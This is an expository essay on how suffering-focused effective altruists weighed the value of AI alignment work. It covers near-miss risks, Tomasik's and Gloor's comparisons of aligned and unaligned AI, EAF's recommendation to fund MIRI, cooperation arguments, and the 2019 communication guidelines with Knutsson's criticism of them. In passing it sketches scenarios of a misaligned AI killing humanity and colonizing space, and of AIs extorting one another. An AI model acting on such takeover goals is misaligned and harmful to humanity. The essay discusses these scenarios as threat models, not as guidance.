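The most detailed answer came from steve2152, who worked on AI safety and declared a conflict of interest. He compared building an AI to throwing a dart. The bullseye is an AI that does what people want, and it scores a lot of points. Some other parts of the board have very negative scores, because an AI with goals vaguely like ours might create astronomical suffering. Missing the board scores zero, and represents an AI such as a paperclip maximizer whose goals don't include creating minds.

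Alignment work could be harmful if AI would otherwise not be even roughly aligned, because it could produce a near miss. But steve2152 expected obvious methods to make AI at least roughly aligned without any help from the alignment community, since everybody who builds an AI wants it to do what they have in mind. Alignment work would then mostly bring AI closer to full alignment.

In terms of the earlier model, he thought that *h* was already close to 100% and that further work would therefore mainly raise *b*. If *h* is 95%, for example, raising *b* from 50% to 60% lowers the probability of a near miss from 47.5% to 38%.

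Language models built since then give this view some support, because training on human writing gives them human ideas about suffering. But an AI can understand an idea without having goals that involve it. steve2152 acknowledged that some kinds of AI might end up with random goals, such as wanting everything in view to be white, even if their makers tried to prevent it.

MichaelStJules wasn't persuaded. He saw a continuum between random goals and human ones, with no obvious point where more alignment would stop increasing risk and start reducing it. Even an AI with goals close to human ones might become more interested in creating sentient beings, or more likely to come into conflict with others. This is partly a disagreement about whether aligned AI is good, which more precise alignment can't settle. In Tomasik's 2014 tally, even a perfectly aligned AI caused slightly more suffering than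 a rogue one.

They also disagreed about what counted as safety work. For steve2152, it included finding out whether anyone should try to give an AI the full range of human values, which might turn out to be a bad idea. He thought it was obviously better to think about dangers such as sign errors in advance than to ignore them. He would bet on a team that spent an hour studying the rules of a new board game over one that spent the hour watching television, even though the first team's plans might turn out badly.

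MichaelStJules replied that work on teaching AIs human values might unintentionally help someone build a dangerous near miss later, even if most safety researchers had concluded that this work was too risky. kokotajlod agreed that, by Yudkowsky's argument, this kind of research was risky, but added that many other factors mattered. Learning about sign errors had mainly made MichaelStJules more uncertain about nearly everything else, so he now preferred to diversify across several kinds of work.

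By the end they had narrowed their disagreement to how much technical safety research involved real trade-offs. steve2152 thought most of it was helpful on some plausible views and harmless on all the others. MichaelStJules thought much more of it involved trade-offs, and suggested building explicit models to see how large they were. Neither gave numbers. Another participant, ofer, defended efforts to prevent extinction, arguing that humanity needs time to reflect carefully before deciding what to do with the future. But he also warned that people who had spent years on AI safety, himself included, were probably biased towards thinking it did good.

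Two years later the Center on Long-Term Risk took a position closer to MichaelStJules's. In its guide to s-risks, the Center warned that making AI slightly more aligned could increase the risk of near misses. It also listed two of Tomasik's older concerns, that malevolent people could control an aligned AI and that human values might lead to far more sentient life. It concluded that alignment work was unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks, and had more confidence in research aimed specifically at preventing near misses and destructive conflicts between AIs.

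## Backing for alignment in 2018: Lukas Gloor's analysis and the advice to fund MIRI

Five years before the Center published that guide, Gloor had taken a more favorable view of alignment. He posted *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* on the EA Forum on 31 January 2018 and revised it until July 2021. He argued that people who mainly want to prevent suffering should expect little from most work against human extinction, and that some of it might even do harm by their standards. But he thought AI alignment was probably good by those standards. By the end of 2018, EAF, where Gloor was in charge of setting priorities, was recommending MIRI to donors.

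### Why most extinction work looked unpromising

Gloor started with two imaginary futures and gave each a probability of 10%. In "business as usual", life on Earth continues as it is, with poverty, disease and factory farms, and nobody ever leaves the planet. In "astronomical suffering", our descendants fill space with beings who live badly, a tenth of them in strong or unbearable pain. He then imagined two projects, one that could turn every business-as-usual future into a paradise and another that could only shift one percentage point of probability from astronomical suffering to business as usual.

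If the two futures contain *B* and *S* units of suffering, the first project prevents 0.1 × *B* and the second prevents 0.01 × (*S* − *B*). The second prevents more whenever *S* is over 11 times *B*, and *S* could be many times larger than that if a civilization spread across galaxies. Gloor therefore advised suffering reducers to work on avoiding the worst futures and leave utopia to others.

Human extinction would make space colonization from Earth much less likely. Like Tomasik, Gloor thought that suffering reducers had more to lose than to gain from colonization, since the universe looks empty and there may be nobody out there to rescue.

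But most pandemics and nuclear wars would leave survivors, as Tomasik had pointed out. Gloor estimated an 80–93% chance that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would only delay space colonization. The delay itself hardly matters over billions of years, so the main question is whether the second civilization would treat its weakest members worse than ours would. Gloor thought this more likely than not.

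His figures allow a rough test. Let *r* be the chance that civilization recovers and colonizes space anyway, and let *k* be the suffering its colonization causes, compared with 1 for ours. Preventing the catastrophe swaps an expected *r* × *k* for 1, so it reduces suffering only if *k* is greater than 1/*r*. At 80% the second civilization has to be 25% worse than ours, and at 93% only about 8% worse. (The test assumes that, without a catastrophe, we are certain to colonize space.)

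Gloor tentatively guessed that the benefits would not quite outweigh the extra colonization. It would not take much to reverse this judgment, and he said that new insights might change his mind. He was a little more confident that a project whose only effect is to help civilization recover after a collapse would increase suffering, and Tomasik held the same view.

Few real projects have only that effect. Gloor's example was alternate foods, which are ways to feed people when ordinary farming fails. They might help survivors rebuild faster and from a better starting point without changing whether they rebuild. A reader added that such foods could stop society from collapsing, so less of the nastiness that follows a collapse would end up in AI. But the reader also wrote that a quick recovery would leave less time for that nastiness to fade before somebody built AI.

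Another reader asked why Gloor was so sure that humanity would recover. He replied that he was mostly deferring to people who had studied the question, and that this was the part of the post he knew least about. He added that survivors would inherit domesticated crops and animals and already mined metals, and that slow growth over a long time could make up for the missing fossil fuels.

### Why extinction by AI is a different case

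Unlike a nuclear war, which sets technology back, an AI takeover results from advanced technology and leaves the AI in place. Gloor expected that the AI would "likely – though maybe not always" colonize space in pursuit of its goals. Human extinction caused by AI therefore doesn't prevent the space colonization that suffering reducers fear.

This is the reason Gloor gave for treating AI separately, but it doesn't yet show that alignment is good. That depends on whether an aligned AI would cause less suffering than an unaligned one.

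Gloor argued that a compassionate AI could cause much less suffering. It might still use simulations and robot workers, but it would run fewer simulations or make them less detailed, and accept slightly less efficient robots that were happy most of the time. He thought this might prevent most of the suffering in a future controlled by AI. Nobody knows whether digital minds can suffer, but because there could be so many of them, he considered even a 5% chance important.

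Tomasik's scores had slightly favoured the unaligned AI. Much of the difference between his view and Gloor's comes from what each counted as success. Tomasik's human-inspired AI does what people want, which includes running violent games with conscious monsters. Gloor's successfully aligned AI has concern for suffering among its goals, and he discussed sadistic owners and uncaring game designers as ways alignment could go wrong. Removing the 115 units for sadists and valued simulations from Tomasik's tally changes the human-inspired total from −228.2 to −113.2, far better than the unaligned AI's −210. Their disagreement may therefore be mostly about how often an AI that obeys people would also be kind.

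Gloor knew that alignment work might not produce compassionate AI, and he coined the term "aligned-ish AI" for everything such work makes more likely, from utopia to disaster. He expected most failed attempts to cause about as much suffering as an ordinary unaligned AI, and a few to be exceptionally bad. For instance, people might settle on an AI's definition of suffering too early and leave out insect-like digital minds that they would have cared about after more thought. An AI with random goals would ignore those minds too, but an AI with human goals would probably create more of them.

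Even complete success is risky, because unaligned AIs could extort resources from an aligned one by threatening to do things humans would hate. Gloor also suspected that a world of competing AIs would contain especially many sentient subroutines, because each AI would have to constantly model its rivals and react under time pressure. Those abilities may be related to sentience.

Gloor weighed these considerations without assigning numbers. He called alignment "roughly neutral or slightly positive" for suffering reducers when the people doing it give little attention to the worst outcomes, and "strongly positive" when they give a lot. His heading for the topic included "high variance".

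So his answer to the marginal question depended on the type of work. He liked research on keeping AI correctable, which gives people longer to notice a mistake, and on AI that does what a human overseer would approve of after thinking for a very long time. Like Yudkowsky, he wanted early AIs to do limited tasks that don't require a full description of human values, and he suggested preventing arms races as one such task. He also considered AI policy particularly valuable and urged people suited to it to make it a very high priority, since a careful and cooperative transition would help almost everyone.

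Gloor was optimistic partly because he expected many alignment researchers to choose methods with several layers of protection, simply because that is sensible when a problem is unfamiliar and complicated, and some to work deliberately on fail-safe measures. But he expected this only if the field was not under strong pressure from a belief that advanced AI was close. Researchers in a hurry might well choose the approach most likely to succeed, regardless of what would happen if it failed. Alignment work would then be closer to his "roughly neutral" case.

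### How much more does suffering have to count?

The longest objection in the comments came from a reader who said that "downside-focused" lumps together people who disagree profoundly. Someone who thinks only suffering counts should perhaps want to destroy the world, the reader argued, while someone who gives suffering a little extra weight may want humanity to settle space and has far more in common with a classical utilitarian. The reader didn't see how one set of priorities could suit them both.

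Gloor answered that he was sorting views by what they recommend in practice. He thought that, for the long-term future, most views fall into one of two camps, with one prioritizing a vast and happy civilization and the other prioritizing the prevention of the worst outcomes. A person who gives suffering a little extra weight belongs in the first camp. He put the border "maybe very roughly" at the point where preventing extreme suffering matters 100 times as much as creating extreme happiness, though in his post he cautiously wrote 100 or perhaps 1,000. On blowing up the world, he replied that no good could come of people sabotaging one another's work.

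The reply addresses the practical worry better than the theoretical one. Two people who are both downside-focused, or both not, can still disagree about whether a particular project is worth its side effects. Which group someone belongs to also depends on what they expect of the future, so a classical utilitarian who became pessimistic enough would count as downside-focused too.

The number 100 appears again in a note in the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Donation Recommendations 2018* (2018), which gives the foundation's view that very good futures are more likely than very bad ones, but only by a factor of about 100. The note doesn't show how the foundation arrived at the figure. In the comments on his own post, Gloor gave a reason to expect some gap: a future civilization would try to bring about very good outcomes, whereas very bad ones require things to go wrong in very specific ways.

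To see what the factor implies, suppose very good futures have a probability of 10% and very bad ones 0.1%. Each very good future contains 100,000 units of happiness, and each very bad one contains 100,000 units of suffering. For the same money, a donor can make very good futures 1% more likely (from 10% to 10.1%) or very bad futures 1% less likely (from 0.1% to 0.099%). The first project creates 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 expected units of happiness. The second prevents 0.00001 × 100,000 = 1 expected unit of suffering.

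| One unit of suffering counts as much as | Value of more very good futures | Value of fewer very bad futures | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of happiness | 100 | 1 | Very good futures, by 100 to 1 |
| 10 units | 100 | 10 | Very good futures, by 10 to 1 |
| 100 units | 100 | 100 | Equal |
| 1,000 units | 100 | 1,000 | Fewer very bad futures, by 10 to 1 |

The break-even weight equals the ratio of the probabilities, which fits Gloor's rough border. If very good futures were 1,000 times as likely as very bad ones, suffering would have to count 1,000 times as much. The break-even weight also depends on what the money can do. If very bad futures are so neglected that the same donation could make them 5% less likely, a weight of 20 is enough.

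This does not mean that EAF expected a wonderful future. Gloor guessed that a nearly perfect one was about 40 times less likely than all the kinds of colonization that bring much less happiness combined. He had first guessed about 100 times, but lowered this to 40 because other people were more hopeful. Very good and very bad futures can both be unlikely, with most of the probability in between.

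The weight also affects which alignment work a donor should prefer. Gloor noted that once researchers have dealt with the obvious ways to cause catastrophic suffering, most donors will want to improve the odds of utopia. For a donor focused on reducing suffering, making a very small risk of such a catastrophe extremely small is still as important as anything else.

### The advice to fund MIRI

The foundation's recommendations were for donors in the bottom row of the table. It put itself first because it was the only organisation devoted to s-risks and had struggled to find other projects it was confident would reduce them. Its new grant-making fund came next. It recommended MIRI to donors who preferred to support a specific organisation.

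The Effective Altruism Foundation ranked itself first, which deserves some suspicion. But in its plans for the following year, it told donors who were unsure where to give that its improved finances were a reason to donate elsewhere (Effective Altruism Foundation, 2018). It had $1.4 million in reserve, enough for 18 months.

The Effective Altruism Foundation gave two reasons for choosing MIRI. It thought MIRI could make good use of considerably more money than other organisations in its field could, and that MIRI's approach to alignment, agent foundations, was the most likely to produce safeguards against the very worst risks. Agent foundations is theoretical research on how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions, including decisions that depend on what other reasoners will do.

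It didn't explain why in the recommendations, but the reason probably has to do with conflict. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Launching the EAF Fund*, from November 2018, lists decision theory among the top priorities because conflicts between AIs could cause enormous harm and how AIs make decisions may affect whether they cooperate. Gloor had praised MIRI's work on bargaining and decision theory for the same reason, hoping it would show how to build AIs that reliably find outcomes that benefit everyone.

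This endorses one kind of alignment research. The fund intended to favour approaches with the lowest risks and work that made failure "comparatively benign". One reader asked whether that phrase could refer to human extinction. A fund manager replied that some managers saw extinction as the lesser evil in the case the reader described, but that this would not affect their grants.

The fund's three managers were Gloor, Tomasik and Jonas Vollmer, one of the foundation's directors. They expected to give away between $400,000 and $1.5 million in the first year and said MIRI might receive some of it. Their first two grants paid for surveys of beliefs about population ethics and for a philosophy student's dissertation on AI and decision theory. Neither grant was for alignment research on teaching machines human values.

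The case for agent foundations was also rather thin, and the advice to fund MIRI was an informed guess made before the relevant research had been done. In December 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation was still planning to study how different alignment approaches affect the likelihood and scale of different failures. A donor would need to know more or less that to judge which approach guards best against the worst failures.

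A gift to MIRI also supported work other than agent foundations. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), the institute's main goals that year were research and growth, and it wanted to add ten research staff by the end of 2019. MIRI wanted to grow because it had begun "new research directions" that needed a larger team and skills that were easier to hire for. Tomasik had suggested in 2009 that donors earmark their gifts, but EAF did not suggest this.

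EAF also helped MIRI raise money. Its project Raising for Effective Giving, which collected donations from poker players, partnered in a matching campaign that winter. Four professional players offered to match up to $200,000 in gifts to MIRI and Raising for Effective Giving.

### Would people or AI make a worse job of space?

Gloor's point that AI would colonize space after killing us also appears in the article by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who argued that preventing extinction has positive expected value on many moral views. They tested their conclusion on the most sceptical view they could construct, one strongly focused on preventing harm and unlikely to change. On that view, most work to prevent extinction looked roughly neutral, but preventing extinction by misaligned AI still looked probably good, because the AI "would also colonize space".

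As with Gloor, that is only half of the argument. For the other half, Brauner and Grosse-Holz asserted that colonization inspired by human values would be better, on nearly all moral views, than colonization by an AI with arbitrary goals, and referred readers to earlier discussions. Their own equations give anyone who counts only suffering a reason to doubt this.

The equations compare colonization by humans with colonization by some other civilization, such as a misaligned AI. They assume the other civilization would achieve a worse ratio of good to bad, and a smaller total of good and bad, since beings with alien goals would create fewer of the things we care about. Suppose human colonization produces 50 units of happiness and 50 of suffering, and the AI's ratio is half as good.

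| Who colonizes space | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| AI, 60 units in total | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| AI, 75 units in total | 25 | 50 | −25 |
| AI, 90 units in total | 30 | 60 | −30 |

Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight always prefers the humans. Someone who counts only suffering prefers the AI if it creates less than three quarters as much happiness and suffering combined, even though its ratio of happiness to suffering is worse. Most moral views therefore favor human colonization, but the views for which the question is most pressing may not.

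In another table of made-up numbers, Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave colonization by indifferent agents a value of −100 on a view focused on preventing harm, and colonization by good agents −10. Their good agents have exactly the values that the reader would hold after ideal reflection. Alignment alone can't guarantee such values, just as it can't guarantee Gloor's compassionate AI, so the case for alignment is weaker than the large gap between these numbers suggests.

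Anthony DiGiovanni published a long critique of their article in 2021, arguing from suffering-focused views. He argued that if human colonization of space is bad, preventing extinction reduces suffering only if *x* is greater than 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that somebody else colonizes space if humans die out and *x* is how many times worse their colonization would be than ours. For a distant alien civilization, *p* may be small, so *x* has to be large. If a misaligned AI kills us, *p* is probably close to 1, so the AI's colonization only has to be slightly worse than ours. If *p* is 90%, for example, *x* has to be above 1.11.

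DiGiovanni thought, very tentatively, that unaligned AI might cause slightly less suffering than humans would, which makes *x* less than 1. The test then fails whatever *p* is. He referred readers to Tomasik's essay for the claim about suffering. Tomasik's totals give an *x* of about 0.92, but a modest change to one of his guesses pushes it above 1. So neither the critique nor the article it criticizes adds much new evidence on AI.

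DiGiovanni's other arguments were about how people would treat digital minds. Someone in 1921 who predicted that moral progress would keep human-caused suffering from growing would have been badly wrong, because factory farming came later. Digital minds will seem even stranger to us than animals do. Brauner and Grosse-Holz were more hopeful. They thought a civilization could avoid most of the suffering of its digital workers and keep most of their productivity, so even a little concern for them would greatly reduce their suffering.

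The history of factory farming is a good reason to doubt that people will show even that much concern, but it is a weaker reason to prefer the AI, because the AI would presumably show none.

DiGiovanni did not reject alignment work altogether. In a footnote, he distinguished work that makes future lives better from work that makes those lives more likely to exist, and suggested that people could prioritize the former. This is close to the advice Gloor gave suffering reducers in 2018.

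## How cooperation with other longtermists shaped the published conclusions

When Tomasik recommended MIRI in 2014, he still hadn't decided whether a friendly AI would cause less suffering than a paperclipper. He decided in MIRI's favor because many people with other values wanted alignment work to succeed, and he thought suffering reducers would achieve more as their allies than as their opponents. FRI took the same view, which could have led its researchers to reach different conclusions, to keep their conclusions but write about something else, or to change only their wording.

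### Trading with people who want to settle space

Tomasik expected space colonization to increase suffering, but he didn't want suffering reducers to try to stop it. He guessed that somebody would go ahead anyway, and that whoever developed the technology would end up with most of the world's power. He preferred a bargain in which suffering reducers accept colonization and the colonizers take more care to prevent suffering. He argued that fighting colonization offered "a very tiny chance of complete victory", while a bargain offered a better chance of partial victory.

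To use made-up numbers, if opposition has a 1% chance of preventing all the suffering from colonization, and a bargain has a 50% chance of preventing a fifth of it, the bargain prevents ten times as much in expectation. A bargain also protects against the possibility that opposing colonization is a mistake. Tomasik thought there was about a 30% chance that colonization would prevent more suffering than it caused, in which case a successful campaign against it would do harm. He at first resisted the argument for cooperation, which he credited to Shulman.

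He gave his reasons at greater length in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014). His main example is a fair shared by two clubs that promote rival text editors, Emacs and Vi. If a club spends an hour organizing the fair, both clubs get 10 new signups. If it spends the hour on its own booth, it gets 15 and the other club gets none. Each club thinks the other's editor is harmful, so it counts each rival signup as a loss worth half a signup of its own. If both clubs help with the fair, each gets 20 signups and values the result at 20 − 10 = 10. In the table, the first number in each pair is the value to the Emacs club.

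| | Vi club helps with the fair | Vi club works on its own booth |
|---|---|---|
| **Emacs club helps with the fair** | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| **Emacs club works on its own booth** | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

The Emacs club and the Vi club are each better off by 10 if they work on their own booth, whatever the other club does. So both neglect the fair and get 7.5 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had helped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by not cooperating, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do.

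Tomasik pointed out that most of life has more than one round. Suppose the fair happens every year, and each club helps until the other fails to, then never helps again. A club that cheats gains 10 once and loses 2.5 at every later fair, so cheating doesn't pay if the clubs expect more than four later fairs. That number depends heavily on how much they dislike each other. The following figures extend Tomasik's example:

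| Harm of a rival signup, compared with the value of one's own | Gain from cheating once | Loss at each later fair | Later fairs needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Half | 10 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Nine tenths | 14 | 0.5 | 28 |
| Equal | 15 | 0 | No number is enough |

In the last row, every gain for one club is an equal loss for the other, so they have nothing to trade. This is a problem for the bargain over space, because someone with strongly suffering-focused values might consider a colonized galaxy about as bad as its supporters consider it good. A bargain can still work if the two sides care about different features of that galaxy. Supporters mostly want colonization to happen, while suffering reducers can ask for changes in how it happens. In 2016, Gloor guessed that an AI built to create happiness could avoid most suffering and still create at least 85% as much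 happiness, which would be an exchange of this kind.

Tomasik also cited the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the most successful strategies never cheated first. His rule was to help people with other values when it requires little sacrifice, and to stop if they refuse to cooperate.

Some of his other reasons were about reputation, since people feel grateful to those who help them and talk about who is fair-minded. He feared that suffering reducers could become despised, much as critics of technology sometimes suffer by association with the Unabomber. He also appealed to moral uncertainty, arguing that a suffering reducer might have held the colonizers' values with different genes or a different upbringing, and might still adopt them after hearing new arguments.

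Most of these reasons apply only when other people can see what you do. Tomasik still advised against cheating in secret, because one slip could ruin a reputation. He added that people who decide not to cooperate shouldn't go out of their way to hide it.

He knew that being nice can fail, and he thought Barack Obama had made repeated concessions to the Republicans and got nothing in return. It is also hard to check whether a large organisation has kept its side of a bargain, since an apparent concession may be something it was going to do anyway. EAF's critics raised this problem in 2019.

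### Reasons that don't depend on repayment

Oesterheld makes a stranger argument for cooperation in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, and summarized it in a section he added to Tomasik's essay. The argument starts with a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without talking to one another. Anyone who cooperates gives every other player $2, and anyone who defects gets $5. The players get $5 each if everyone defects and $38 each if everyone cooperates.

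Defecting earns you more whatever the others do. But if the players think alike, your decision to cooperate is evidence that the others will cooperate too. Cooperating costs you $5, so it is worthwhile if it leads you to expect at least three more cooperators among the other 19. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Many decision theorists reject it because your choice does not cause anyone else's.

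Oesterheld applied the idea to a universe so large that it contains distant beings who reason as we do but want different things. A suffering reducer might have to choose between reducing suffering by 1 more unit and creating 100 units of something those beings value, such as art or happy societies. Somewhere else, an art lover may face the opposite choice. If the two reason similarly enough, the suffering reducer's generosity makes it more likely that the art lover is generous too.

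Oesterheld thought superrationality had few implications on Earth, where we usually have better evidence of what others will do and most people don't reason this way. It can't explain why MIRI or a large donor would return a favour. But it does bear on AI, since Oesterheld thought that perhaps the most important practical step was to make sure future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory. EAF had decision theory in mind when it supported MIRI the following year.

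Vinding (2020) made a more practical argument in *Why altruists should be cooperative*. He thought the most worrying s-risks probably involve deliberate harm, and that most deliberate harm grows out of conflict or hatred. Altruists who needlessly provoke people could make this worse, and could make the things they care about a target for revenge. On this view, cooperation reduces suffering whether or not others cooperate in return.

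Vinding also described the ordinary gains from compromise, in which two groups might each achieve, say, 80% of their aims instead of wasting effort trying to defeat each other. He warned that groups can also be too accommodating, since people like to conform and fear confrontation.

### From an undecided comparison to an endorsement

Tomasik's support for MIRI is the clearest case of cooperation changing a conclusion. He published his endorsement and his undecided comparison on the same page of his website, Reducing Suffering.

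His scores for the two kinds of AI help explain why a little cooperation could be decisive. They imply that moving one percentage point of probability from rogue AI to human-inspired AI adds about 0.18 units of suffering. Suppose human-inspired AI has a 40% chance of taking charge, and that supporting its developers persuades them to be slightly more careful about suffering. Their extra care would help in all the futures they control, not just in the one in a hundred that the alignment work had changed. Reducing the suffering in those futures by only 0.2% would cancel the added 0.18 units.

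The difficulty is that supporting alignment may not make developers any more careful. They might have been just as careful without the support, or they might accept it and change nothing.

Tomasik had no firm opinion about MIRI's direct effect, so he deferred to other people's wishes about it. Despite his interest in cooperation, he still objected to promoting space colonization and disaster recovery.

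He also hoped that an aligned AI might itself act as a compromise between different values. That hope is part of the comparison of futures, and he later lost most of his confidence in it, which left mainly the argument for trade.

The same effect is harder to find in Gloor's favourable judgment of 2018, because he argued mostly from how much suffering each kind of AI would cause. Cooperation did limit the EAF Fund's decisions. One of its managers explained that the fund would avoid projects that were slightly good on some plausible moral views but very bad on others.

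### Two sets of guidelines

In 2019 EAF tried to influence how other people wrote about the future. Vollmer, Torges, Gloor and Althaus (2019) wrote *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* for effective altruists who focus on reducing suffering in the long-term future. They began in March 2019 and meant the advice to cover everything from social media to scholarly publications. They asked readers not to share the document without permission. Simon Knutsson, a former FRI researcher who became its main critic, later put the 10 September version on his website.

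The four authors were worried about people who hold three beliefs at once:

- The future will probably contain more disvalue than value.
- One should always do whatever seems best by one's own values, even against common sense and most other people's wishes.
- It is good to take one's ideas literally and look for unconventional ways of acting on them.

They feared that someone who believed all of this might try to cause human extinction or sabotage efforts to prevent it. EAF already argued against the second belief. It considered the third a core idea of effective altruism and did not want to discourage it in general. The authors therefore proposed advocating the first less.

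In their guidelines, Vollmer and colleagues generally recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". Authors who still wanted to discuss that question should include some of the best arguments against their own position, even where academic norms did not require it. Authors could also circulate sensitive texts privately. Vollmer and colleagues wanted authors to choose honesty over cooperation where the two conflicted.

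The first belief is ambiguous because it can depend on someone's values as well as their predictions. Vollmer and colleagues wrote that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive "on empirical grounds", which presumably means that they expect far more happiness than suffering. But suppose a future contains 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, and someone thinks it takes 1,000 units of happiness to make up for one of suffering. To them, the future is worth 100 − 1,000 = −900. Someone can therefore expect far more happiness than suffering and still hold the first belief, which the guidelines discouraged people from promoting.

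The guidelines do not prescribe any conclusion about alignment, but authors should consider whether their writing might lead a reader to want to cause extinction or disrupt efforts to prevent it. An essay concluding that unaligned AI would cause less suffering than aligned AI could easily have that effect. The authors also had practical reasons to want good relations with alignment researchers. They hoped for joint research retreats and better access to large donors, and expected mistrust to keep suffering reducers out of valuable alignment work.

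The companion document is by Nick Beckstead, who worked at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked people who write about preventing extinction to acknowledge that humanity could survive and still have a tragic future, for example because of alignment failures or conflict between AIs. He also asked them to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that it is very valuable for many future generations to exist.

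The recommendation that mattered most to EAF was to discuss ways of preventing astronomical harm, including approaches to alignment designed to reduce it. Beckstead said authors should do this only if they were comfortable with it, their audience was likely to be receptive, and they followed EAF's guidelines. He told them not to support proposals they found unpromising or cite work they thought undeserving.

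MIRI, the Open Philanthropy Project, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism endorsed Beckstead's guidelines, as did Bostrom, Shulman and the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Their endorsement did not cover EAF's document, which lists no endorsers. In a message to Knutsson, Torges mentioned "reservations" about endorsing among people at the Global Priorities Institute, a research group at Oxford University.

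### Knutsson's criticism

Knutsson was a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University when Torges sent him both documents on 18 July 2019. That month, the Open Philanthropy Project awarded EAF $1 million, a grant that Beckstead and one other person had investigated. Knutsson objected to the guidelines and, on 29 July, proposed that FRI take him off its website, which it did. He published his criticism on 16 October (Knutsson 2019) and kept revising it until 2022.

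Knutsson's best evidence is what people wrote to him. When Torges sent him the guidelines, he explained that EAF would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". Torges thought this was worthwhile because, in return, more widely read authors would take EAF's concerns into account, and he said that EAF had already commented on a forthcoming book by Ord. A week later he asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of *The World Destruction Argument*, which a journal had just accepted. Knutsson declined, and Torges did not pursue it.

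Knutsson also reported that Vollmer had spoken to someone who was about to quote the paper on the EA Forum. Vollmer told him he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. On another occasion, Torges contacted a philosophy professor who was going to give a seminar on whether extinction would be good overall. Knutsson did not know what Torges had said to the professor, so we can't tell whether Torges tried to change the seminar.

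The more serious question is whether EAF wrote its guidelines in return for the grant. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that the Open Philanthropy Project might not have made the grant without them. This evidence is second-hand and doesn't establish that the grant depended on the guidelines. He also suspected that people behind the guidelines wanted to suppress ethical views that competed with their own, but this was conjecture.

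Knutsson asked both organisations. According to him, Torges replied on 4 November that he couldn't share further information, and three days later that EAF did not want to discuss the matter with Knutsson. In a separate account, Knutsson wrote that the Open Philanthropy Project's communications officer told him the organisation had nothing to add to its public page about the grant. He summarised the replies because he did not have permission to quote them. The replies neither confirm nor rule out a condition on the grant.

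Readers were not very sympathetic. In the forum discussion *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, Peter Hurford thought it reasonable to have guidelines against encouraging people to end the world. He also objected that Knutsson had hardly tried to check his claims or let the people he accused respond. In 2018, before the guidelines existed, Knutsson had shown an earlier, substantially different version of the essay to the people who later wrote them. After Hurford's comment, Knutsson asked questions that went unanswered, which makes the objection about letting people respond less convincing where the guidelines are concerned.

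EAF gave its own account in *Effective Altruism Foundation Plans for 2020*, which Vollmer posted on the EA Forum on 23 December 2019. It published both documents and admitted it should have done so sooner. It also regretted not asking for feedback more systematically, which had left some people in its network dissatisfied.

EAF wrote there that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. So EAF itself saw a connection between cooperation and funding. That connection doesn't require an agreement, since donors often prefer to support groups they trust. But the grant was large for EAF. Spread over two years, it came to $500,000 a year, about half of the foundation's planned budget for 2020.

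### Was it a fair trade?

One reader of EAF's plans thought the two documents required unequal concessions. The reader argued that people who want a happy future already think astronomical suffering is bad, so mentioning it is a small concession for them, while suffering-focused authors had to present arguments against the moral views that made them suffering-focused.

This is Tomasik's old problem of telling a real concession from something the other side would have done anyway. Here there is some evidence of a change. EAF reported that the two communities had worked together very little until 2018. In May 2019 it held a workshop near San Francisco on preventing harm from AI, and 21 researchers from places such as DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI attended. Participants rated it about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. The workshop is relevant because people can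 agree that astronomical suffering is bad without ever spending time on how to prevent it.

We can't tell how much of this came from the guidelines. The workshop took place before Torges sent them to Knutsson, and it may have resulted more from years of meetings and requests for feedback.

EAF replied to the reader that the two documents were fairly similar, since both groups of authors were asked to represent their own views honestly and to mention arguments that mattered to the other side. It also thought balanced arguments would persuade more effective altruists to care about suffering. The reader accepted that the arrangement might be fair, but still saw a difference, because suffering-focused authors had to discuss objections to their ethics, while the other authors only had to discuss practical dangers.

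Knutsson's complaint was partly about people who had never agreed to any trade. EAF can give up some of its own advocacy in return for influence. It is less clear that EAF can make the same concession on behalf of someone like Knutsson, a philosopher in Stockholm, who would give something up and might get little in return. The guidelines were voluntary for outsiders, but Knutsson understood them to be binding on anyone EAF employed or funded, and he was told, in effect, that he could probably get funding if he followed them.

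### What suffering reducers stopped emphasizing

EAF said that, after asking people in the wider movement for feedback, it had decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on preventing s-risks, and it encouraged others to do the same. It added that it considered the research more pressing anyway. Cooperation and its own priorities were both reasons for the change, so we can't tell from this account how much each contributed.

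The change doesn't mean EAF had become more optimistic. When Tomasik last updated his essay in July 2019, it still put the probability that colonization would increase suffering at about 70%. In their guidelines, Vollmer and colleagues linked to the part of that essay where he argues for cooperation. His estimate explicitly leaves out the effects of compromise, so it could stay the same while his advice changed.

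Researchers still published unfavourable conclusions about alignment, including in DiGiovanni's 2021 critique and the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2023 guide. When somebody asked EAF whether the guidelines discouraged people from arguing that other causes deserved priority over preventing extinction, it replied that such arguments seemed fine. It was more cautious about advocacy of voluntary human extinction, which it thought might inspire riskier content.

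The guidelines make silence harder to interpret. If few suffering reducers published arguments for preferring unaligned AI after 2019, they might have found those arguments weak or kept them in private documents. Their published work is easier to take at face value, because both sets of guidelines put honesty ahead of cooperation.

### Rewriting the definition of an s-risk

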